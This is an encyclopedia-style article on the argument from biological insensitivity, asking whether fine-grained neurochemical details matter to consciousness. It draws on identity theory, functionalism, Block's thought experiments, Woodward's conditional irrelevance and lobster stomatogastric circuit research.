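# The argument from biological insensitivity: do fine-grained biological details matter to consciousness?

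## What counts as a fine-grained biological detail, and why it is in dispute

The argument from biological insensitivity, in the philosophy of mind, holds that the chemical and molecular details of a nervous system, such as which neurotransmitters pass between its cells, make no difference to whether a creature has experiences or what those experiences are like. The dispute is over whether a theory of consciousness can leave out those details without missing something that experience depends on. Philosophers worked out the pieces of the argument separately, in debates that go back to the 1950s, when several of them began to ask whether a sensation could simply be a process in the brain.

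The word "consciousness" has many uses, but here it means phenomenal consciousness, the way a state feels to whoever is in it. When someone has a toothache, nerves in the tooth respond to damage, and the person presses a hand to the jaw, chews on the other side and tells the dentist which tooth it is. An observer with enough equipment could record all of that, but the person also feels the ache, and that feeling is phenomenal consciousness. Philosophers usually define the term with a phrase of Thomas Nagel's: a state is conscious in this sense if there is something it is like to be in it. The philosopher John Searle, in *Consciousness*, gives the contrasting example of a brick, since there is nothing it is like to be one.

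### From one neuron to the next

Most of the disputed details concern how one nerve cell affects another. The voltage inside a resting neuron is about 70 millivolts lower than in the fluid outside. When the neuron fires, ion channels (proteins that form pores in the cell's membrane) open and let sodium ions rush in, which raises the voltage sharply. Other channels then let potassium ions out, and the voltage falls again. This pulse, called a spike, lasts about a millisecond and travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre.

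At the end of the axon, the spike opens a different set of channels, which let in calcium. The calcium binds to proteins on packets of a transmitter chemical, and some of the packets fuse with the membrane and empty into the synaptic cleft, a gap of about 20 nanometres between the two cells. The transmitter diffuses across the gap and binds to receptors on the receiving cell. Receptors for glutamate typically let positive ions into the cell, raising its voltage slightly. If the transmitter is GABA, they typically let in chloride, and the voltage falls or stays low. A neuron in the cortex may receive thousands of such inputs, and it fires its own spike when their combined effect pushes its voltage past a threshold.

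Several things in this sequence could be different while the outline stayed the same:

- The transmitter. Glutamate does most of the exciting in the human cortex, but the nerves that make human muscles contract do it with acetylcholine.
- The receptor subtype. Glutamate binds to AMPA receptors, which open and close quickly, and also to NMDA receptors, which are slower, admit calcium, and stay blocked by magnesium until the cell's voltage has already risen.
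- The ion channel. Sodium and potassium channels come in many subtypes, which open at different voltages and close at different speeds.
- The neuromodulator. Dopamine, serotonin and similar chemicals mostly work by setting off reactions inside the receiving cell, which change how readily it fires for seconds or longer.
- Metabolism. Spikes run down the difference in ions between inside and outside, and pumps in the membrane restore it with energy that the cell gets mainly from glucose and oxygen.

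Fine-grained biological details are facts about a nervous system below the level of which cells are active when, such as which receptors a neuron has. A complete record of every neuron's spikes and their timing is a coarser description that leaves these details out. In a real brain, a different receptor will often change the spikes, and nobody doubts that different spikes can mean a different experience. The dispute is about cases in which the chemistry changes but the organisation above it stays the same.

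The log of spikes may not be the right boundary between coarse and fine-grained detail. Searle lists the levels at which neuroscientists have tried to explain consciousness. Most work with neurons and synapses. Gerald Edelman preferred maps of many neurons, and Walter Freeman preferred clouds of them. Roger Penrose and Stuart Hameroff proposed microtubules, which are protein filaments inside the cell. If they are right, even a full inventory of transmitters and receptors would be too coarse.

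### Three views of a toothache

The type identity theory holds that a toothache is a kind of brain process in the way that lightning is a kind of electric discharge. U. T. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart set the view out between 1956 and 1959, and Smart restates it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory*. On this view, the experience and the process are one thing, which people had to discover by theory and experiment, as they did with lightning. The word "type" means that the claim is about kinds, so all toothaches of a given sort are brain processes of a given sort. The stock example is that pain is the firing of C-fibres (a class of thin nerve fibres), but Derek Shiller's *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness* (2023) notes that this was only ever a placeholder and finds few credible identifications since. Shiller lists neurochemistry,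 neural connections and the structure of neurons among the attributes by which identity theorists pick out their kinds of brain process. Identity theorists can therefore readily hold that transmitters matter to consciousness, but they are also free to choose coarser kinds. Smart expected his toothache today to be very similar to his toothache yesterday, quite similar to his wife's and somewhat similar to his cat's. He compared the case to hedges clipped into peacocks, which have the same overall shape but differ in their twigs. How alike two brain processes are depends on how abstractly one describes them, and a sufficiently abstract description would leave out transmitters such as glutamate.

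Functionalists identify the toothache with a role. It is the state that tooth damage causes and that in turn makes someone worry, want it to stop, and put a hand to their jaw. The physical state that plays this role in a given creature is called its realizer, and anything that can play the role can be one. Putnam (1975), in *The nature of mental states*, proposed that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" and denied that it is a physical-chemical state of the brain. He modelled such states on the states of a computing machine, which a table of transitions defines completely. Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for a dime. In state 1, a dime gets a Coke and leaves the machine in state 1, while a nickel gets nothing and puts it in state 2. In state 2, a nickel gets a Coke, a dime gets a Coke and a nickel in change, and either coin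 returns the machine to state 1. These transitions fully define state 2, which could physically be a position of cogs or a charge on a chip. Functionalists think that wanting something, or being in pain, is a state of this general kind in a vastly larger table (with probabilities in place of fixed transitions, in Putnam's version).

Functionalists also have to choose a level of detail. Block distinguishes those who base the table on common-sense psychology, where inputs are things like nearby objects and outputs are body movements, from those who base it on scientific psychology and may count signals in particular neurons as inputs and outputs. He calls the scientific version Psychofunctionalism. A table could in principle be even more detailed, with separate entries for events at single receptors. It would still be a functional description, but few systems other than brains would fit it.

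Biological naturalism began as Searle's name for his own view and now covers a family of views on which consciousness depends on biological properties and not on computation alone. Searle holds that brain processes cause consciousness and that it is a biological phenomenon in the same sense as digestion or photosynthesis. Closer to Truth's *Searle's Biological Naturalism* reports that he chose the word "biological" because he thinks biology is the right level at which to account for the existence of consciousness. The comparison with digestion suggests that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as a computer model of a stomach digests no food. Searle allowed that an artificial machine might be conscious if it had the right causal powers, just as an artificial heart pumps blood, though nobody yet knows which powers those are. Later proponents of biological naturalism include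 Peter Godfrey-Smith and, in recent work, Block and the neuroscientist Anil Seth. Shiller suspects that such views are dualist in spirit, since they seem to treat consciousness as distinct from the biology that produces it. Searle rejects the label and says that consciousness is a state the brain can be in, much as liquidity is a state of water.

Searle's account of biological naturalism leaves open whether neurotransmitters matter to consciousness. In *The Problem of Consciousness*, he attributes all the variety of conscious life to "variable rates of neuron firings" in different neuronal architectures, and says that neurons and synapses are, as far as anyone knows, the crucial functional elements. Firing rates are a coarse-grained detail. Someone could agree with him that consciousness is as biological as digestion and still think that swapping one receptor subtype for another would make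 no difference to it, as long as the cells kept firing at the same rates.

### Too narrow or too generous

The best-known case against the identity theory rests on multiple realization, the idea that different physical states can realize the same kind of mental state in different systems. Putnam argued that an identity theorist must find a single physical-chemical state that occurs in every creature in pain, whether mammal, reptile or octopus, and in no creature that cannot feel pain. He granted that evolution might have produced the same state more than once, since octopus and mammalian eyes are strikingly alike although they develop from different kinds of cell. But the identity theorist needs a single physical-chemical state for every kind of psychological state. The theory fails if even one, such as hunger, has different chemical bases in mammals and octopuses, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly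 probable that some such case would be found.

Block notes that a difference in materials is not enough to make the argument work. Wood, metal and glass have different microstructures but can all be at the same temperature, because they can share an average molecular energy. Two brains that use different transmitters might likewise share some less obvious physical property, and that property might be the one that matters for pain. Block replies, on the functionalists' behalf, with a challenge to name a physical property that all possible realizations of a machine table share and nothing else has. This challenge has force against an identity theory meant to cover every possible mind, but less against someone who wants to know only whether glutamate matters in human beings. Balari and Lorenzo describe a growing number of philosophers who object that functionalists never thought hard enough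 about when two brain states are the same state. Without an answer, nobody can say whether the mammal and the octopus have one realizer between them or two. The identity theory still has defenders, including Polger in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, and Hill (2019), in *Mind, identity theory of*, regards the question as open.

Block's paper supplied terms that people still use in this dispute. A theory is chauvinist if it wrongly implies that some systems lack mental states, and liberal if it wrongly implies that some systems have them. Functionalists accuse identity theorists of chauvinism, and Block accuses functionalists of liberalism. He asks us to suppose that a billion people in China each carry a two-way radio and follow a simple rule about which signal to send when. Satellites display the current state for all to see, and the radios connect the whole system to an artificial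 body. For an hour, the people together carry out the machine table that describes you. A functionalist of the simple machine-table kind has to conclude that the nation itself, over and above its citizens, has the mental states you would have, such as a toothache. Block thinks it is at least seriously doubtful that there is anything it is like to be that system.

Block concedes that this doubt is not proof, since no physical mechanism looks like a plausible seat of experience, and a lump of grey tissue looks no better than a crowd. But we know brains can be conscious, because we have them. Functionalists can reply that this supports consciousness in brains without being evidence against it in crowds. Some accept that the nation would have a mind. Others tighten the theory to exclude the nation, but Block argues that each tightening brings chauvinism back, so no version of functionalism avoids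 both faults.

In another case, which bears more directly on chemistry, Block imagines people smaller than an electron who fly fleets of minute spaceships so precisely that the fleets behave like the particles in our atoms. You settle in their part of the universe, eat and breathe the matter these fleets make up, and after a few years consist mostly of it. Block thinks you would feel pain exactly as before, because your synapses would work in the same way. He writes that, as far as anyone knows, changes that don't affect the synapse's electrochemical mechanisms don't affect the mind. So even Block, a prominent critic of functionalism, accepts that experience is insensitive to the physical facts underlying those mechanisms. Most functionalists would draw the line between what matters to experience and what doesn't at a much higher level. The two sides disagree about the transmitters, receptors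 and channels that lie in between.

Where we draw the line between fine and coarse detail affects which animals count as conscious. Shiller observes that if pain is a kind of activity in circuits like ours, described in fine detail, then dogs, fish and octopuses probably do not feel it, because their circuits are too unlike human ones. If pain is a coarser kind of activity, more of these animals could feel it.

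Whether fine-grained biological details matter also affects whether a machine could be conscious. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) defines computational functionalism as the view that computational organisation determines consciousness. It sorts objections to digital consciousness by grain, according to whether they concern what a system computes, the procedure it uses, or the physical material that implements the computation. An appeal to neurochemistry is usually of the last kind, and if it succeeds, a program could copy the organisation of a human brain and feel nothing. If it fails, it still doesn't follow that any computer is conscious, since exact timing or continuous, non-digital signals might be necessary, or a computer might implement the right organisation in the wrong way. The moral stakes are large in either case, because a machine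 that can suffer has a moral claim on its makers.

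## The argument, premise by premise

The argument has no standard wording, but it comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

1. The insensitivity premise: as long as a nervous system keeps its functional organisation, changes to its fine-grained biology make no difference to thought, report, introspective judgement or behaviour.
2. The bridge premise: whatever makes no difference to thought, report, introspective judgement or behaviour makes no difference to consciousness.
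3. The conclusion: as long as a nervous system keeps its functional organisation, changes to its fine-grained biology make no difference to consciousness.

Functional organisation is the pattern of causal relations among a system's inputs, internal states and outputs, whatever the system is made of. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, Chalmers (1995) specifies a functional organisation by listing the system's components, the states each component can be in, and the rules of dependence between them. These rules give each component's next state and the system's outputs as a function of the inputs and the earlier states of all the components. The specification doesn't include what kind of thing each component is. Block's Coke machine has an organisation of this kind, with one component and two states.

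Suppose someone has a toothache, and overnight an engineer replaces every NMDA receptor in her brain with a synthetic one that passes the same current at the same moments. Every neuron fires as it would have fired anyway. According to the insensitivity premise, she will still hold her jaw in the morning, tell the dentist which tooth it is, and judge that it hurts more than it did yesterday. The bridge premise adds that if her behavior and judgments are unchanged in this way, the tooth still hurts, and hurts in the same way.

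Neuroscience can test much of the insensitivity premise. It can't test the bridge premise in the same way, because that premise is about cases in which the patient would say and do the same things on either view. Peter Godfrey-Smith mainly disputes the insensitivity premise. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes his view as "fine-grained functionalism", on which the material matters in practice because important details of function depend on it. Block doubts the bridge premise. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), he holds that we should take seriously the possibility that a different mechanism could carry out the same computation and yet consciousness would be lost.

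How much the argument relies on each premise depends on how finely we describe the organisation. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to fix all of a system's behavioural dispositions, and thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain. At that grain, the behavioural part of the insensitivity premise is true by definition, so the argument depends almost entirely on the bridge premise. A coarser grain, such as the average activity of each brain region, would give a more surprising conclusion, but the insensitivity premise could then easily be false.

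If the introspective judgement that a tooth hurts partly consists in feeling it hurt, then nobody can know that the swap leaves the patient's judgements unchanged without already knowing that it leaves her experience unchanged, and the insensitivity premise assumes what the argument is meant to prove. To avoid this, "judgement" has to mean a functional state, the one that leads her to say that it hurts and to book an appointment, and "thought" has to be defined functionally too.

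### What "makes no difference" means

Let F be a system's functional organisation, B its fine-grained biology, and C its being conscious (or its having some particular experience). A first attempt at the conclusion in symbols is:

P(C | F, B) = P(C | F)

In words, the experience is as probable given both the organisation and the biology as it is given the organisation alone. Someone who knew exactly how a brain was organised would learn nothing more about its experiences by finding out which receptors it had. When this holds, F "screens off" B from C.

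If the equation is a claim about observed frequencies, it is trivially true. Every creature so far with the organisation of a human brain has also had human biology, so B does not vary among them. The equation would hold even if consciousness depended on glutamate. The argument therefore needs a claim about what would happen if somebody changed the biology and kept the organisation the same.

The philosopher of science James Woodward supplies a suitable notion, which he calls conditional irrelevance in *Explanatory Autonomy* (2018) and restates in a set of workshop comments, *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023). Suppose that changes to either upper-level or lower-level variables can affect some outcome. The lower-level variables are conditionally irrelevant if, once the upper-level variables have their values, no intervention on the lower level that respects those values changes the outcome.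 Woodward's example is fluid flow, which the standard equations describe in terms of pressure, density and velocity. The molecules matter, since the equations might not hold if the forces between them were different. But most of what matters about them enters through a few parameters such as viscosity, and given those, further changes in the molecules don't affect the bulk flow. A functionalist can similarly claim that, once the functional variables have their values, further changes in the synapses don't affect a toothache.

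Conditional irrelevance is a stronger claim than multiple realization. If an octopus and a human can both be in pain, and their chemistry differs, then at least two chemistries can support pain. Conditional irrelevance requires that any chemistry can support it, provided the organisation stays the same.

Irrelevance can also be partial. *Autonomy generalised*, which builds on Woodward's account, allows for cases in which some lower-level details are irrelevant while others still matter. One could therefore consistently hold that, given the organisation, transmitters are irrelevant but metabolism isn't. Woodward also always defines irrelevance relative to an outcome. For example, classical theory explains a good deal about dilute gases without quantum mechanics, but it gets their specific heats wrong.

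The argument needs a bridge premise from reports to consciousness because insensitivity is relative to an outcome. The insensitivity premise implies that changing the biology B while preserving the functional organisation F doesn't change the probability of a person's report R, so P(R | F, B) = P(R | F). Nothing about consciousness C follows from this by probability theory alone. Given F, biology could still determine whether someone feels pain without affecting what they report. If only beings with living neurons could feel pain, a person and her silicon copy with the same organisation would both say "it hurts" with probability 1, but the probability that it did hurt would be 1 for her and 0 for the copy.

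A related idea comes from work on mental causation. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo asks whether my pain or the underlying brain state makes me wince. He answers with a principle of proportionality, that a cause should include everything its effect requires and nothing more. One candidate cause screens off another if the effect would still have occurred had the first occurred without the second. So if I would have winced even if a different neural state had produced the same pain, the pain screens off the neural state and is the better candidate for the cause.

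Yablo's pain case supports the argument less than it seems to. The effect in his example is a wince, which is behaviour, so the case at best illustrates the insensitivity premise. It also assumes that the same pain could have had a different neural basis, which is very close to what the argument is meant to establish. Yablo says only that the pain is the better candidate "to the extent that" the wince would still have happened.

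His account has critics on other grounds. He compares the relation between a pain and a brain state to that between red and crimson. *Crimson brain, red mind* argues that the comparison fails, partly because specific shades of one colour exclude one another, while the physical states underlying a mental state need not. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, argue that proportionality is irrelevant to whether higher-level causes can be autonomous. I don't think the argument depends on resolving either dispute, since conditional irrelevance doesn't require pain to be related to the brain as red is to crimson, or to be the most proportional cause of anything.

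### Relevant, but only through function

The argument allows that chemistry can affect experience by changing which cells fire. When a dentist injects a local anaesthetic, for example, the drug blocks sodium channels in the nerve, so spikes from the tooth stop reaching the brain and the ache goes away.

Bostrom (2003) treats the brain's own chemicals the same way. He says that neurotransmitters and nerve growth factors clearly play a role in human cognition and learning, but affect experience only through their direct or indirect influence on computation. He adds that if experience can't differ without some difference in synaptic discharges, then a simulation of a brain needs no detail below the level of the synapse. Chalmers likewise says that the brain's chemistry is not directly relevant to the existence of consciousness but may be indirectly relevant. So a drug's effect on experience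 doesn't by itself count against either of them. An opponent has to show that the drug changed experience without changing the brain's organisation, and whether it did depends on what the description of the organisation includes.

A simple model of one synapse shows how much this can matter. The synapse has 10 release sites. When a spike arrives, each site independently releases a packet of transmitter with probability p, and each packet raises the receiving cell's voltage by q, in arbitrary units. These effects add up, so the mean effect of a spike is 10pq, and the variance, which measures how widely the effect scatters around the mean, is 10p(1 − p)q².

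| | Synapse A | Synapse B |
|---|---|---|
| Release probability p | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Effect per packet q | 1 | 2 |
| Mean effect | 5 | 5 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| Chance that the effect is 8 or more | about 5% | about 22% |
| Chance that the effect is 5 or more | about 62% | about 47% |

Synapse B releases half as often as synapse A, but each packet has twice the effect, so the two have the same average strength. Suppose the receiving cell fires when the total effect reaches 8. Synapse A reaches that threshold only if at least 8 of its 10 sites release, which happens about 5% of the time. Synapse B needs only 4 sites to release, which happens about 22% of the time. If the threshold is 5 instead, synapse A makes the cell fire more often.

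If the description of the organisation records only average strengths, it doesn't screen off p and q from the firing, because synapses with the same average strength can differ in p and q in ways that affect what the next cell does. A description that includes p and q for each synapse does screen off the details beneath them. Many arrangements of proteins and calcium channels could produce a release probability of 0.25, and in this model it doesn't matter to the firing which of them a synapse has. These arrangements are like the molecules in the fluid, and p and q are like its viscosity.

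The difference between A and B can also disappear when many synapses act together. With a hundred such synapses acting at once, the mean effect is 500 and the standard deviations are about 16 and 27, so both would almost never reach a threshold of 800. Experiments would have to determine how often real circuits average such differences away. The model also establishes nothing about experience, only that "the same organisation" can mean two things, and that only one of them fixes the spikes.

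### How much the conclusion claims

People who agree that the chemistry doesn't affect whether a system is conscious may still disagree about whether it could change what an experience is like. Philosophers use two imaginary cases to discuss this. In a case of absent qualia ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience), a system has your functional organisation but feels nothing. In a case of inverted qualia, it sorts colours exactly as you do, but red things give it the experience that blue things give you. Someone could think that absent qualia are impossible but inverted qualia are possible, and so hold that the organisation guarantees some experience while the chemistry determines which. *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* (Saad 2024) mentions a theory of this kind, on which function fixes the structure of experience and biology helps to explain why we don't have inverted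 experiences with the same structure.

Chalmers rejects both cases. His principle of organizational invariance holds that any two systems with the same organisation, at a fine enough grain, have qualitatively identical experiences. This is stronger than claiming that a change which preserves that organisation can't abolish an experience, since a change can alter an experience without abolishing it.

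The conclusion also has versions that differ in scope. A narrow version covers healthy human brains, and implies that your toothache and your neighbour's can be alike even if your receptors differ somewhat. A broader version covers any chemistry that evolution might have produced, and the broadest covers silicon. Evidence for the narrow version doesn't automatically support the others. Saad points out that the science of consciousness mostly studies what makes a difference within human subjects, and that even a perfect correlation between experiences and neural states in humans would have no immediate bearing on machines. The same experiences might correlate just as perfectly with functional states, and studying humans alone can't show which of the two a machine would need.

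The claim may be about consciousness or about how to study it. Woodward observes that neuroscientists know a great deal about the biochemistry of neurotransmitters, the growth of synapses and the wiring of brains, and that a workable theory of cognition or emotion has to leave most of this out. He says that "we hope" the omitted detail is effectively irrelevant. Someone modelling visual awareness could omit neurotransmitters to keep the model workable and have no opinion on whether they matter to what seeing is like. If the model succeeded, that would be some evidence that neurotransmitters don't matter to whatever it predicts, which will usually be reports and behaviour.

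Chalmers, by contrast, proposes a law of nature. He grants that a system with our organisation and no experience is at least intelligible, but argues that no such system could exist in a world with our laws of nature. A dualist could accept this. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, notes that Chalmers's argument supports a weaker conclusion than some people may expect from a principle of substrate independence.

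Denials of the conclusion also vary in strength. Campero and colleagues grade objections to digital consciousness by how strong they are. The mildest deny that computation fully explains consciousness but leave open whether a digital system could be conscious. Stronger ones say that building the right structure digitally faces serious practical obstacles, and the strongest say that digital consciousness is impossible. Someone who thinks that neurochemistry matters to experience could hold any of these positions.

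### Which biology, and whether any

Saad's "biological requirement" is the thesis that, under the actual laws of nature, having an experience requires having a biological state. Saad doesn't defend this thesis. He proposes that the biological case against conscious machines depends on it, because all and only the views that rule out such machines on purely biological grounds imply it.

The requirement is much weaker than the identity theory, which identifies a toothache with a particular state. The requirement is only that a conscious creature must have some biological state or other, which need not be the experience or be enough to produce it.

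Consciousness could therefore require some biology even if it doesn't matter which. In the same way, an adult needs food, but it may make little difference whether she lives on rice, bread or potatoes. P(C | F, B) could have the same value for every biological B and be zero for silicon. Swapping one transmitter for another, or comparing people whose receptors differ, only tests one biology against another, so no amount of such evidence would refute the claim that consciousness requires biology.

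Some existing theories could take this form. According to global workspace theory, a mental representation becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to the systems that use it. A neuronal version of the theory describes the workspace in neurobiological terms, and Saad classes it as a hybrid of functional and biological conditions. A hybrid theorist might insist that neurons do the broadcasting and not care which transmitters they use. (The theory doesn't force anyone to insist on this. Stanislas Dehaene, one of its main developers, seems open to conscious machines.)

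A defender of the argument can reply that the premises apply to silicon too. If replacing all of a brain's biology would leave thought, report, judgement and behaviour unchanged, the bridge premise implies that it would leave consciousness unchanged. That is a fair reading, and it contradicts the hybrid theory. But it doesn't refute the biological requirement, because perhaps only living tissue can have the organisation in question. Saad calls such views "tethering" views. On the version he thinks people discuss most, experience depends on functional states, and the laws of nature tie those states to biology, for example because only a functioning brain can produce them. Someone who holds this view can accept the argument's conclusion and still deny that a computer could be conscious.

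### The argument from robustness

People make a quicker argument in informal debates about machine consciousness. If consciousness depended on exact physical details, it should be fragile, but it isn't. People remain conscious after serious brain injuries, on hallucinogens and other drugs, and as their neurons die. Animals with very different nervous systems seem to be conscious too. Its proponents conclude that consciousness must depend on what a brain does and not on its exact physical details.

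The usual reply is that experience might depend on chemistry by degrees, so that a partial change in the chemistry brings a partial change in the experience. Hallucinogens fit this view at least as well as they fit the original argument, since people who take them stay conscious but have very unusual experiences. Robustness is evidence that consciousness can survive some chemical disturbance, but it is much weaker evidence that chemistry makes no difference to what experience is like. It also isn't evidence against a biological requirement for consciousness, since all the subjects who stay conscious still have living brains.

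The examples also fail to hold functional organisation fixed. A stroke kills neurons and a hallucinogen alters their firing, so function and chemistry change together. If consciousness surviving a change were enough to prove that whatever changed is irrelevant to it, the stroke case would also prove that functional organisation is irrelevant, which functionalists deny.

A companion argument starts from sleep and anaesthesia, in which people lose consciousness although the brain's structure hardly changes. This suggests that consciousness depends on the brain's activity, and most opponents can agree. But anaesthesia changes the brain's chemical activity as well as its electrical activity, so the comparison can't show whether consciousness depends only on the pattern of activity or also on the chemistry that carries it.

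## How much biological detail brain function depends on

To test the insensitivity premise, researchers need to know what a circuit does, measure or change its biology, and check whether it still does the same thing. They cannot yet do this for the judgement that a tooth hurts, because nobody knows which of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons make that judgement, or how. The most complete evidence comes from a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters.

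### Twenty million lobster circuits

The cluster is the stomatogastric ganglion. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order, repeatedly throughout the animal's life. A pacemaker group of one AB neuron and two PD neurons, all electrically connected, fires first and inhibits the other two groups. When the inhibition wears off, the single LP neuron rebounds with a burst, and the PY neurons follow. All the chemical synapses in this circuit are inhibitory, including those that use glutamate. The others use acetylcholine, which acts more slowly here.

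Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004), in *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, asked how precisely a lobster's synapses and channels must be set to produce this rhythm. Their simplified model had one neuron for each group and seven synapses. Each neuron had eight membrane conductances, which measure how easily ions flow through particular sets of channels. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, all of which behaved like real neurons of their type. They then gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from zero to a value high enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage fixed. They simulated all 20,250,000 resulting circuits, which combined 150 sets of cells with 135,000 sets of synaptic strengths.

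About 20% of the circuits produced bursts in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test, using recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed if 15 measures of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst and the gaps between bursts, all fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' averages. The 452,516 circuits that passed, 2.2% of the total, included all 150 combinations of cells. Even among circuits that matched a chosen rhythm to within 10% on all 15 measures, most synapses still ranged from absent to the strongest value tested.

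Neuroscientists call this degeneracy, meaning that different underlying components produce the same activity or function. The genetic code is degenerate in the same sense, because several DNA triplets can specify one amino acid. A defender of the insensitivity premise would hope to find degeneracy, because no one could tell from the rhythm alone which conductances had produced it.

But in the same simulations, a circuit with parameters picked at random from the tested values would fail the strict test about 44 times in 45. The synapse from LP to PY had to be weak, and it exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the successful circuits, although values up to 100 were tested. The choice of pacemaker cell largely set the tempo. Some circuits with identical synapses produced completely different rhythms because their neurons had different channels. A later set of working model circuits shows a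 similar mixture. According to *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?*, seven of the 15 parameters in that set spanned more than 94% of their allowed range, but the other eight didn't.

The transmitters mattered too. In some of the simulated circuits, PY fired before LP, the reverse of the normal order. The pacemaker in these circuits inhibited LP mostly through slow acetylcholine synapses and PY mostly through fast glutamate synapses, so PY recovered first. Exchanging the two transmitters at those synapses could therefore change the order in which the stomach muscles contract. But the simulation represents the transmitters only as a fast synapse and a slow one. A third chemical with the same speed and strength as acetylcholine would have had the same effect, so chemistry matters here through its effect on function, as Bostrom and Chalmers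 allow.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich question whether a database of models can settle how real circuits are built. The simulations show that many settings would work, but real lobsters might use only a few of them. Prinz and her colleagues acknowledge that a real pyloric circuit also has to produce other patterns when modulators such as peptides reach it, and that many of the 452,516 circuits might fail to do so.

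### What real crabs have in common

Measurements from living animals answer part of this criticism. Crab ganglia are useful here because their neurons are large and few, and researchers can find the same neuron in different crabs. Schulz, Goaillard and Marder (2006), in *Variable channel expression in identified single and electrically coupled neurons*, measured three potassium currents in the LP neuron and the messenger RNA (mRNA) for the channels that carry them. The currents and the mRNA both varied two- to fourfold between crabs. Tobin, Cruz-Bermúdez and colleagues (2009), in *Correlations in Ion Channel mRNA in Rhythmically Active Neurons*, found three- to ninefold ranges in neurons that drive the crab's heart. So real animals differ widely in details that are unimportant according to the insensitivity premise.

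But they don't differ at random. In Schulz's crabs, the two PD neurons of a single animal had similar amounts of RNA for two of the channels, though these amounts varied a good deal between animals. Tobin and her colleagues found that many pairs of channels rose and fell together. *Ionic current variability and functional stability in the nervous system* (2014), a review, argues that such correlations can help keep a neuron's output stable. If a cell with twice as much of one channel usually also has twice as much of another, the cell may depend on their ratio and not on either amount. Doubling only the first channel might then produce a very different neuron, and a survey of healthy crabs would not reveal this.

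The variation that does occur has some effect. Goaillard and colleagues (2009), in *Functional consequences of animal-to-animal variation in circuit parameters*, recorded the pyloric rhythm in 69 crabs. A full cycle took from 0.53 to 1.44 seconds, but each group of neurons started and stopped firing at about the same fraction of the cycle in every crab. In 22 crabs, the team also measured how much of the inhibition reaching the LP neuron came through glutamate and how much through acetylcholine. The mixture varied widely, and LP tended to start firing later in the cycle when the acetylcholine component was stronger, with a correlation of 0.77.

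This correlation across crabs doesn't prove that the acetylcholine caused the delay, although a slower synapse would be expected to cause one. Whether the crabs' different chemistry shows up in the output depends on which outcome one measures. The bursts come in the same order in all the crabs, but the exact moment at which LP fires varies with the chemistry. A stomach may work equally well despite small shifts in timing, but nobody knows whether the same is true of human thought.

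### From varied cells to multiple realization

Kenneth Aizawa and Carl Gillett use biological variation to argue that human psychological properties are multiply realized, both between people and within one person over time. In *Multiple Realization and Methodology in the Neurological and Psychological Sciences*, they take most of their evidence from the visual cortex. The layout of cells that respond to lines at different angles varies between monkeys of the same species. In adult animals, a small percentage of dendritic spines, the tiny knobs on which many excitatory synapses sit, appear or disappear over a few months. They grant that nobody has yet traced such differences up to a particular psychological ability. In *Levels, Individual Variation and Massive Multiple Realization in Neurobiology* (2009), they expect the same pattern at many levels of the nervous system, because biologists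 find that individuals differ at all of them.

Aizawa and Gillett make a more complete case with colour vision. The light-sensitive protein in a man's red cones may have either of two amino acids, serine or alanine, at position 180. The two versions absorb slightly different wavelengths of light, but men with either one can read the numerals in the Ishihara test, which uses plates of coloured dots, and so count as having normal colour vision. Aizawa and Gillett conclude that different proteins realize the same ability.

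Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro think this makes multiple realization far too easy to achieve, because a difference of a single molecule would be enough. Aizawa replies in *The multiple realization of human color vision revisited* (2022) that only differences which contribute to the ability count. The two proteins also differ in electrical polarity, but this isn't a second realization because polarity doesn't contribute to colour vision. Gillett had earlier made the same point with two aluminium corkscrews, one tinged yellow by a trace element. The tinge doesn't help pull corks, so both corkscrews realize the ability in the same way.

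This answers the charge that any difference is enough, but the cone proteins are still weak support for the insensitivity premise. They absorb light differently, and a finer test than the Ishihara might separate the two groups of men. In *The autonomy of psychology in the age of neuroscience*, Aizawa and Gillett (2011) accept that scientists sometimes respond to a difference in realizers by recognising individual differences within one psychological property. Their example of transducin fits the premise better. This protein passes the signal on after the cone has absorbed the light, and Aizawa says that differences in its properties don't affect which colours a person can tell apart.

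Other philosophers are unconvinced about multiple realization in general. Blog of the APA's *On Multiple Realization* (2017) presents a limited identity theory, on which some psychological capacities are neurological processes and others may not be, and judges that the usual evidence often falls "well short" of definitive cases. Figdor (2010), in *Neuroscience and the Multiple Realization of Cognitive Functions*, argues instead that neuroscientists already have their own concept of multiple realization, called degeneracy, which they use when different brain areas or networks can serve the same cognitive function. But even if Figdor is right, the premise needs more than multiple realization. In the lobster simulations, hundreds of thousands of circuits worked but nearly 20 million didn't, so a function can be realized in many ways and still depend on the details.

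### Same rhythm, different breaking points

Two circuits that behave alike under normal conditions may behave differently under stress. Crabs live in water whose temperature changes with the tides and seasons, and temperature affects every protein in the ganglion, though not all to the same degree. According to *Individual Variability, Statistics, and the Resilience of Nervous Systems*, this is why Eve Marder's laboratory began to study temperature. If different crabs produce the same rhythm with different amounts of each ion channel, it is far from obvious that they would all keep that rhythm when all the proteins change at once.

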